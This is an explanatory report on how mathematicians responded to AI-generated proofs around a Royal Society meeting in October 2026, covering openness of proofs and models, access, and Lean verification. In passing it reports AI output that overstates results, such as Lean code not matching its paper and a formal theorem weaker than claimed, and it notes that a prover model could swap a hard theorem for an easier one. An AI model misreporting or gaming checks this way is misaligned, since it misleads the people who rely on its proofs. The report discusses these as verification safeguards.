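# How mathematicians proposed to handle AI-generated proofs at the Royal Society meeting of October 2026

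## The Royal Society meeting and the proofs that prompted it

On 29 October 2026, more than 300 mathematicians and others attended *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a meeting in London at the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences. Over the previous two months, the American company OpenAI had published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and then hundreds of other papers. Nearly all of this work came from an AI model that nobody outside the company could use. Attendees discussed how mathematicians should handle AI-generated proofs, meaning proofs whose arguments came mainly from an AI model, regardless of who wrote them up.

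### Conjectures, proofs and referees

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but nobody has proved. Proving or refuting one can take more than a century. Fermat stated his Last Theorem in 1637, and nobody proved it until 1994–95. Leonhard Euler made a conjecture in 1782 that stood for nearly 180 years before three mathematicians refuted it, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026).

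A proof is a chain of reasoning that shows a statement must hold in every case. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, gives the example that two even numbers always add up to an even number. Checking cases such as 2 + 4 and 10 + 6 suggests this pattern but doesn't prove it. The proof is that any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. By contrast, one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Mathematicians build new proofs on old ones, so an unnoticed error can undermine every later result that depends on it.

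Mathematicians usually post a new proof first as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read and that no journal has yet accepted. A journal then sends the paper to referees, specialists who read the argument and advise the editors on whether it is correct and worth publishing. A proof can be too long for referees to check fully. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

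Formalisation means rewriting a statement and its proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Most people use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built a shared library of definitions and theorems in it. If Lean accepts a proof, the logic holds, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the ordinary one.

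### From single results to 722 papers

AI models were already settling individual research problems in the first half of 2026. In May OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields Medal winner Tim Gowers, verified it and wrote it up. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spent a weekend working with AI and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. Mathematicians understood that result quickly, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by *The Guardian*.

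On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the hardest and most important in the field. The work took 88 hours and millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI said it had tried its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* described the resulting paper as 166 pages long, with little of the explanation that mathematicians normally supply. It came with a Lean formalisation, but a Cambridge-led team later found that the code does not match the paper.

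Within days, on 11 September, two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter protesting that AI companies were using open problems as a benchmark for their models, to the detriment of mathematics. By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 of their colleagues backed it. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking the Society to tell government and the media that the pace of AI development was an emergency. Citing evidence from their own subject, they wrote that AI models now worked at the level of the top human mathematicians in many areas, and that one had to assume comparable strength in cybersecurity or the design of biological agents, as Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reported. Their letter was about danger to humanity at large, while the October meeting was about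 mathematics, but some of the Society's own members had been pressing it about AI for six weeks by then.

Later in September OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training. The company also helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which recommended how companies should release such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

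On the night of Tuesday 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers online at once, produced by what it calls an internal frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and this one was not available to the public. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The prompt included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI sells. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated this at between $100 and $1,000 per result, far less than the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort.

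The most admired paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, which narrows higher up. In 199 pages, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). People edited this paper for readability, which was an exception to the usual procedure.

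Some of the papers also depend on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The problem is to determine whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. A referee therefore could not vouch for the theorem by checking that paper alone.

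The number of problems OpenAI had solved depends on what one counts, and newspapers counted differently. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total, but its online repository sorts the 722 papers into 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI claimed solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. OpenAI's figure of 372 is therefore a count of families, some of which hold only partial progress.

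The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported "at least 372" solved problems, which is more than the company had claimed. According to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), *The Observer* gave the figure as 377. Infobae does not explain the extra five, and the same article also mentions more than 370 results. Leech and colleagues provide a more useful breakdown. By their tally, OpenAI claimed a full solution in 63% of the 372 cases, or about 234, and a solution in special cases for another 27%, or about 100. The 234 claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the 4,000 problems posed. OpenAI did not publish which problems the model failed to solve.

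At release, 127 of the results had a Lean formalisation, by the Hindustan Times' count. Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formalisation at 42%, or about 156 results. OpenAI had promised to add more as it obtained them, which may explain the difference. By the same date, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three others, none of which had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs on this scale are normal at the edge of research. The volume was new, however. In May nine mathematicians had looked after one result, and now there were 722 papers, many of them more than 100 pages long.

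On 26 October, three days before the meeting, OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. The second was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be. The third was a proof about Yang–Mills theory that OpenAI did not publish.

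### The meeting of 29 October

Green and Keating, both fellows of the Royal Society from the University of Oxford, hastily convened the meeting in response to these events. Keating, who is also a vice-president of the Society, later told *The Guardian* that the October papers had felt like a flood because there were so many, across so many fields, and that mathematicians had felt almost besieged.

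More than 300 people attended in person, according to both the Royal Society and *The Guardian*. *The Guardian* reports another 700 online, while Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports over 750 online and a packed lecture hall. VietNamNet's *Nước mắt nhà toán học sau 'cơn bão' lời giải từ AI*, which also draws on *The Guardian*, calls it a closed meeting. That is hard to reconcile with the online audience and the recording that the Society has since put on YouTube.

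Green opened the day by saying that mathematics could be heading for a golden age, but that "much of what we value is under threat". The programme covered much more than the October papers. According to the Royal Society's description, speakers and panellists discussed the use of AI in discovering and verifying proofs, the continuing importance of human understanding, and the consequences for publishing, recognition, research culture and people early in their careers. The description, which appears in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, names the two organisers and no other speaker.

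*The Observer* reported that three Fields medallists attended the meeting, and it quoted one medallist, Martin Hairer, along with Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, and Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described plenty of excitement about what AI could do, mixed with some nostalgia for the start of the year, when people still led the work. Many of those present criticised the AI companies for producing papers that people can barely read and announcing results without their details, and they did not think the companies were keeping their promises to be more open.

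According to *The Observer*, the meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies, although Plus Maths wrote that mathematicians had met to "decide on their response". The proposals that came out of the meeting are therefore those of individuals and do not carry the authority of the meeting or the Royal Society.

### What the records can show

Nobody voted at the meeting, so it matters who said what, and where. The recording is the best evidence of speakers' exact words and of whether anyone in the hall objected, but it doesn't include remarks that participants made to journalists.

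The Royal Society published its own summary note on 16 November. The Society says the note captures "some of the main points and observations" and reflects the range of views, but is not a verbatim record. If a proposal is in the note, somebody probably raised it at the meeting, but the note is weak evidence of how much support it had. People may also have raised ideas that the note leaves out.

Marianne Freiberger and Rachel Thomas published their Plus Maths article on 4 November, within a week of the meeting. The early date is an advantage because they wrote it before the Society's summary existed and before the next major result. However, the article covers only what two journalists selected from a full day.

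Newspaper interviews need the most care, because they mix remarks made at the meeting with remarks made elsewhere. Infobae's article on the meeting includes a complaint by Terence Tao, the Fields medallist who has been the most prominent voice in this debate, but Tao had made it to *The Observer* the month before. The article doesn't make clear whether Bridson, Caraiani and Hairer were addressing the meeting or talking to a reporter. *The Guardian* published its interviews in the last days of November, about a week after Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the alarm in them is partly about something that happened after the meeting. It identifies only one of the mathematicians it quotes, Keating, as having taken part. Infobae and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος also print these remarks in translation, which makes them poor evidence for the exact wording of an argument, though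 good enough for the gist.

### Five tasks

At a symposium at Stanford in the spring of 2026 Tao had argued that it was no longer enough to ask whether AI can generate or verify a proof. His test was whether somebody can give a talk about the proof and take questions, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reported. He called the work needed to reach that point digestion: simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to other mathematics. The Royal Society's programme added the institutions, in the form of journals and of recognition for the people involved. Taken together, these give five tasks for every AI-generated proof, roughly in the order in which they come up:

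1. Opening it: giving other mathematicians the full proof, and possibly access to the model that found it.
2. Checking it: establishing that the argument is correct and that it proves the statement it is supposed to prove.
3. Explaining it: digestion, in Tao's sense.
4. Publishing it: deciding where the proof should appear, and who should referee it.
5. Crediting it: deciding whose name goes on the result, and what recognition is due to those who checked it, explained it or did the earlier work behind it.

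## Opening the proofs and the models to other mathematicians

Mathematicians who ask AI companies to be more open can mean three things: that the company publishes the whole proof, that anyone can read and understand it without paying, or that other people can use the model that found it. A company can do one of these without the others. Anyone could read OpenAI's 722 papers of 6 October for free, but nobody outside the company could run the model that wrote them. When OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof on 26 October, outsiders could neither read the proof nor use the model.

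### Publishing the whole proof

According to Infobae, Keating said AI could bring the golden age that Green had talked about when he opened the meeting, but that the companies must set out their results in full if mathematicians are to check them and learn from them. He may have said this to *The Observer* and not at the meeting. The condition matters in practice because OpenAI relies on outside mathematicians to turn its output into something the rest of the field can use, and they can't do that with a proof they haven't seen.

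*The Economist* made a broader complaint in November, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. It reported mathematicians' view that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and may create an illusion of progress. Its example of an error is the mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. But Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had published both, so the example is weaker than the article suggests. The mismatch fits better with Kevin Buzzard's point. Buzzard, of Imperial College London, said in his talk at the meeting that the companies do only one part of the job.

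The most detailed account of what a full release should contain comes from outside the meeting, from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an external board and they decided to create an independent group instead. Its nine members include Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid and have no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

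According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, AGMAI wants companies to put results in scientific repositories, add Lean formalisations, explain how they selected the problems, and fund experts to analyse the results. Explaining the selection would do the most to prevent an illusion of progress. For example, readers would see the October papers differently if they knew that OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the problems it had posed.

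The group also advised companies not to give chosen individuals early access to results. It warned that doing so makes access unequal, lets companies use the reputations of the people they pick, and biases the choice of who judges the work.

### Three results and three kinds of release

On 26 October OpenAI chose outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results in its new manuscripts. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into scientific understanding. The shepherds recommended a different kind of release for each manuscript.

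The manuscript proves Sogge's local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns solutions of the wave equation and had been open since 1991. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had previously proved only up to three dimensions. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI published the model's output directly and left it to interested researchers to write their own explanations.

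OpenAI published its model's output on the exponential time hypothesis with a Lean proof, and recruited a group to explain it. The hypothesis concerns problems such as 3-SAT, in which a computer has to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. The time needed to try every combination grows exponentially with the number of values, and under the hypothesis no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The model found an algorithm that does, and that also counts all the combinations that work, using only a modest amount of memory. The group included Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999. The proof was already online, so other computer scientists could study it without waiting for the group's explanation.

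They did have to wait for the physics result. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists and let them decide whether to release it. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, a Polish report on the arrangement, members of OpenAI's expert groups are unpaid volunteers who sign no confidentiality agreements and may share the material and publish their own conclusions. Under those terms, the physicists could have published the proof on the first day, but they chose to hold it back.

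### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had never proved that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent without simplifying approximations. Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires that proof and a proof of the "mass gap", which would show that the theory contains no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved existence but not the mass gap, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s.

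The model produced its proof on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI says it then waited for the Lean formalisation because the work was so long and complex. The formalisation was ready on 16 October, according to the company's announcement as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's mathematics and physics blog at Columbia University. Ten days later OpenAI announced the result publicly and gave the 1,147-page proof to the committee. The Nobel laureate David Gross chairs the committee, and its other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

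The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. On 3 November it was still checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in mathematics and physics. On 10 November it said it was satisfied and published the code, which is about a million lines long. It withheld the 1,147 pages written in ordinary language, which its members did not claim to fully understand. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that nobody had yet given a reason for withholding them.

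The full proof has since appeared. On 25 November the committee put all its remaining material online as it had received it. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained the wait in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI had brought them an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought they were responsible for checking it before passing it on. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anybody, not only OpenAI.

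The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that the manuscript did not properly credit the earlier work behind it. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a group like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post preprints and moderators hold submissions for a few days. But they accepted that a group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. They want physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and have promised not to delay anything in the meantime.

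Soon after the announcement, AGMAI had called for immediate release. Witten and Jaffe, who wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, were therefore in groups with opposite positions, since Witten belongs to AGMAI and Jaffe to the committee. Woit went further than AGMAI, arguing in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had served OpenAI's publicity and left people who knew the subject unable to find out what the company had done.

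The critics have the stronger argument, because OpenAI had already announced its result when the committee held back the evidence for it. When arXiv holds a paper, it also holds the title and abstract, so the public hears nothing until the paper is available. One of Woit's readers made the same objection in a comment on his post. The committee's checks were clearly useful, but it could have made them before the announcement, or in public after it.

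The hold made it harder for Woit to assess the result. On the day of the announcement he could only guess what OpenAI meant by "existence", and he suspected that it might apply only to a small volume of space. Once the Lean code was out, he compared the theorem with the official statement of the problem and argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had established a weak form of existence, which the statement expressly rules out as a solution to that half of the prize problem. After the release of 25 November he could also examine OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles. He objected that the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. Witten, by contrast, called the proof a "very important milestone". Physicists can now consult the proof when they argue about these points,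 which they couldn't do in October.

OpenAI was responsible for more of the delay than the committee, although the committee received most of the criticism. Everyone could read the proof eleven weeks after the model produced it, and nearly seven of those weeks passed before OpenAI announced the result.

### Paying to understand mathematics

Even when a proof is published in full, people may have to pay to understand it. Bridson fears that, in the long term, companies will hoard knowledge behind paywalls, and that paying for a chatbot will be the only way to understand a piece of research. Infobae reports that he found it deeply objectionable for private bodies to own fundamental knowledge.

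OpenAI has given away hundreds of papers, but a proof can be free to download and still be too long for anyone to read unaided. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced after the meeting, consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, or about 250,000 pages, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Someone who read a page a minute for forty hours a week would need two years to finish it. Woit also cites the work on Yang–Mills theory by Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, and Ethan Sussman. They post their work publicly as they go, and they say they have an existence proof in four dimensions too, but it takes up tens of thousands of unchecked pages, and Woit considers it useless in that form.

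The obvious way to deal with so much text is to have another AI model explain it. People did this with the Yang–Mills proof. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive and publish documents like the one the committee was still withholding. So outsiders could start explaining the proof without the model that had found it, but they still needed a capable model, and somebody has to pay to run it. If the explanations are free online, as these were, everyone can use what one group paid for. Bridson's fear would come true if companies stopped publishing formal proofs, or if each reader had to buy their own explanation.

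### A board like CERN's

Bridson's other fear is about access to the models. He asked why the companies should decide who gets to use them, and on what criteria. He contrasted this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A research board there decides who gets access, on the advice of scientific committees.

At CERN, a group of universities and institutes first writes a letter of intent describing the physics it hopes to do and the detector it wants to build. A committee of scientists reviews the letter, questions the group and, if it likes the idea, asks for a full technical proposal. The committee then makes a recommendation to the Research Board, chaired by CERN's director-general, which makes the decision. The funding agencies of the countries involved agree who will pay for what and monitor the spending. Once the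 detector is running, the collider supplies collisions to it and the other detectors, and physicists access the data through their institute's membership of the experiment. For smaller experiments, which use CERN's other beams, the committees also recommend how much beam time each should get, and CERN schedules them.

Infobae does not report any explanation from Bridson of how such a board would work for AI. The biggest obstacle is that the companies own the models. CERN's board can allot use of the collider because member states pay for it and CERN controls it. A board for AI models would need the companies to sign over a fixed share of their computing, and the agreement would have to cover unreleased models, since mathematicians can already buy access to the released ones.

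A board would also have to work much faster than CERN's. ATLAS and CMS, the collider's two largest experiments, submitted letters of intent in 1992 and waited years for approval. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training its internal model on 28 August and had the Navier–Stokes proof and more than 100 other results by 21 September. A committee that met every three months could have had no meeting between those dates.

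A mathematician who submitted a problem to an AI board would have to worry that the company would solve it first with its own model while the proposal was under review. Physicists don't have this worry about the Large Hadron Collider, because nobody has a private copy. AGMAI recommended that companies not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all. It warned that doing so could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Without some rule of this sort, a board's decisions about access would mean little.

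The running costs look manageable by comparison. If each result costs roughly $100 to $1,000, as estimated for the October papers, $5 million would pay for 5,000 to 50,000 results. It would cover very few efforts on the scale of Navier–Stokes, so the board would have to choose carefully which problems to spend that much on.

### The Simons fund

The closest existing thing to Bridson's board is a fund announced two weeks before the meeting. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, leaving the foundation to provide the other $5 million. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to its model Claude.

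The foundation manages the money and awards it, partly through an open call for proposals. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* lists workshops, conferences, lectures and special programmes among the activities the foundation will support. Researchers are to use them to evaluate recent AI results, learn the new tools and develop shared standards. The companies have also promised AI tools and computing to researchers the foundation supports in mathematics and other basic sciences. David Spergel, the foundation's president, said that the community, not "any single company or institution", should drive the discussion of how to use these tools.

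This meets part of Bridson's objection, because a foundation rather than a company picks the recipients. It still falls short of an arrangement like CERN's. OpenAI promised access to "our models", which may or may not include unreleased ones. The companies can also decline to repeat their gift, whereas CERN's member states are obliged by treaty to keep paying.

Caraiani objected to the fund's eligibility limits. No institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply to use the models, and she said the same is true of most countries. Infobae, which reports this, doesn't say what rule excludes them or whether the foundation or the companies set it. Caraiani belongs to the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so she is presumably objecting to unfairness rather than asking for more AI. The exclusion also adds to the contrast with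 CERN, where Romania has been a member state since 2016 and Romanian physicists help run experiments on the collider.

Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney had raised the same problem in April in *Human-machine mathematical collaboration with modern AI*, a talk for the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. He warned that unequal access to models and computing threatens "the fundamental democracy of mathematics" (Williamson, 2026). Pure mathematicians in poor countries could always compete with those in rich ones if they had access to the literature, because they needed little else. The literature alone isn't enough to compete with a colleague whose model settles open problems overnight.

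OpenAI has since made a broader offer than the fund. On 16 November it expanded a programme to give 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Science* news page. If Romanian mathematicians qualify, this largely answers Caraiani. But the programme runs through ChatGPT, so it presumably covers only the models OpenAI has released, not internal ones like the one behind the October papers. Bridson's question also remains unanswered, because OpenAI decides who gets access.

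### Models that no company controls

Mathematicians could avoid the companies' terms by using open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers produced by training, and run it on their own hardware. No company can then withdraw access or choose who uses it. Infobae reports that Hairer dismissed this option in remarks to *The Observer*, saying open models can't compete with the most advanced ones. He called it an enormous problem that two American companies would control one of the main tools of research.

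How much this matters depends on what a mathematician wants the model for. Hairer is right that a weaker model is little use for being first to solve a famous problem. Explaining or checking a published proof is less demanding, and a model somewhat behind the best may be good enough. An open model that lagged by only a few months would also let outsiders attempt the same problems later and see how much depended on the company's private methods. Access would still be unequal, because a university would need the computers to run the model, which was half of Williamson's complaint.

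Mathematicians could instead build and govern their own tools. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) called for academic infrastructure with open-source code, transparent decisions and community oversight, so that the field would depend less on any single company. Their article came out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. They argued that this infrastructure would also make it easier to find out what AI mathematics costs, how much energy it uses and what data the models were trained on. They cited Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover, two models from 2025 that write proofs in Lean, as open alternatives to the companies' systems. Both models predate the jump in ability of autumn 2026, so their existence doesn't resolve Hairer's point.

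The proposal is strongest on the parts of the work that mathematicians already run. The Simons Foundation helped fund the development of Lean, and mathematicians maintain its shared library, which the AI companies also use. Commelin and colleagues want clear licences for such libraries, so that companies can't exploit them commercially without crediting the people who wrote them. They also want the community to own the benchmarks on which companies test their models. Mathematicians could do all this without a frontier model, and it would give them some bargaining power with the companies that have one.

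A publicly funded frontier model would be a much bigger undertaking. The millions that OpenAI spent on the Millennium problems paid for running a model it had already trained, and training one costs far more. A public body would then have to keep training new models to keep up. Neither Infobae nor *The Economist* reports that anyone at the meeting proposed a public model. Governments could more easily pay for computing time on open-weight models, or buy access to commercial models and let a board of mathematicians allocate it. Either option would give countries like Romania access without waiting for a public model, though companies would still own the commercial ones.

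### What companies might reasonably keep secret

Few of the people asking for openness want companies to publish everything. Bridson accepted that some secrets are legitimate, such as a technique that could break the encryption protecting commerce on the internet. Most of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so whoever first read a proof containing a fast method could use it to steal.

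In early December Number 10 recorded fears that four formalised papers from Anthropic threatened post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI immediately published the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which shows that a large class of problems is easier than computer scientists had assumed, though it doesn't attack any code. The press accounts of the meeting don't mention any proposal for who should decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish. At present the company that finds the result decides. Software engineers who discover a security flaw usually tell the people who can repair it before they tell the public. A similar practice could work here, and it would limit secrecy to the time that repairs take.

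OpenAI's case for caution concerns its models more than its proofs. OpenAI said in its September statement that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications, so developing and deploying these abilities responsibly matters beyond mathematics. It was still working out how to deploy them more broadly. This is a reasonable ground for keeping a model internal for a while, since a system that can settle open problems in number theory might also find weaknesses in encryption for anyone who asked. It is not a reason to withhold a finished proof about needles or quantum fields. For the Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI argued instead that something so long and complex should wait until it was formalised, and that argument stopped applying on 16 October.

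Bridson also agreed that intellectual property deserves protection, but he objected to private ownership of fundamental knowledge. His position would let a company keep its weights and training methods private, but not a theorem. OpenAI's release of 6 October met that standard. Mathematicians who also want to use the model need a further argument, such as Hairer's about who controls the main tools of research.

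## Checking that an AI-generated proof is correct

Kevin Buzzard said at the Royal Society that AI companies do only one part of the job, which the Hindustan Times presents as a point about checking. A company that releases a proof with Lean code has shown that the code runs without errors. It may not have shown that the code proves the right theorem, or that the code's argument matches the one in the paper, which is what people will read and build on.

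The newspaper gives just this one line of the talk, and neither it nor Infobae reports that any speaker proposed a standard procedure for the rest of the job. The practice of Lean users, together with the problems that came to light this autumn, suggests five steps:

1. Confirm that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the ordinary mathematical statement.
2. Inspect the definitions behind the statement, and any axioms that the code adds.
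3. Run Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic.
4. Run other kernels, which different people have written independently.
5. Compare the formal proof with the written paper.

### What the kernel certifies

Lean relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which, as The Indian Express explains, relates statements to types and proofs to programs. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. In Lean, a theorem is also a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces something of that type. The kernel checks the proof by checking that the program has the right type. If a step applies a theorem of the form "if P, then Q", the kernel accepts Q only if the program supplies a proof of P.

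People rarely write out these programs in full. A person or an AI model gives Lean short commands, Lean expands them into a complete proof, and the kernel checks it. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the commands, and the kernel rejects every wrong attempt, however many a model makes.

The kernel takes the definitions as it finds them, however, and some of Lean's definitions would surprise a mathematician. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero. The definition has two rules. The first is that n − 0 = n. The second is that n − (m + 1) is the predecessor of n − m, where the predecessor of 0 is 0. For every natural number n, it follows that

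n − (n + 1) = pred(n − n) = pred(0) = 0.

Lean's kernel accepts n − (n + 1) = 0 as a theorem when n is a natural number. A reader who saw this equation in a paper would expect −1 and think there was a serious mistake. To get −1, the person writing the code has to tell Lean that n is an integer, a type that includes negative numbers. Forgetting to do so can also make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic a − b + b always equals a, but in Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5.

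Default values like this can also hide a definition that makes no sense. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines a number as the smallest natural number n for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers, so it accepts the definition and then a theorem about a number that doesn't exist under the textbook's definition.

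The kernel checks only that the formal conclusion follows from the formal definitions and axioms, so it can accept a proof even if a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests.

### Is it the right theorem?

At Stanford in the spring, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told mathematicians that they were responsible for checking whether statements and definitions capture the paper's intended meaning. He expected this to remain "a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily.

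A mathematician needs to read only the statement and its definitions, so the work can be modest even when the proof is enormous. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the company's Lean code, has two main theorems on Navier–Stokes. Both state that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One theorem covers fluid filling all of space and rules out only solutions with bounded kinetic energy. The other covers flow that repeats periodically. OpenAI identifies them with two of the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem, so a mathematician can compare the formal and official versions. The reader has to look for details such as the outside force, since a theorem without it would answer a different question.

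Software can help once people agree on a formal statement. SafeVerify, a tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, checks whether one compiled file proves the theorems stated in another. Organisers of a benchmark have used it to check some of the solutions submitted by AI developers. SafeVerify stops a model from replacing a hard theorem with an easier one, but somebody still has to make sure the reference file states the theorems correctly.

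Developers have also tried giving this job to another AI model. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews each translated statement and sends it back until the translation is faithful. The system then locks the statements and starts looking for proofs. Locking them first is sensible because a model that can change a statement while trying to prove it could replace it with an easier one.

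Meta's experience suggests that an AI reviewer isn't enough. In the spring of 2026 the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. It relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. According to comments that Bastounis and colleagues reproduce, a Lean user named Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted all of this code. Models have improved a great deal since the spring, but the example shows that Lean can accept code whose statements are wrong.

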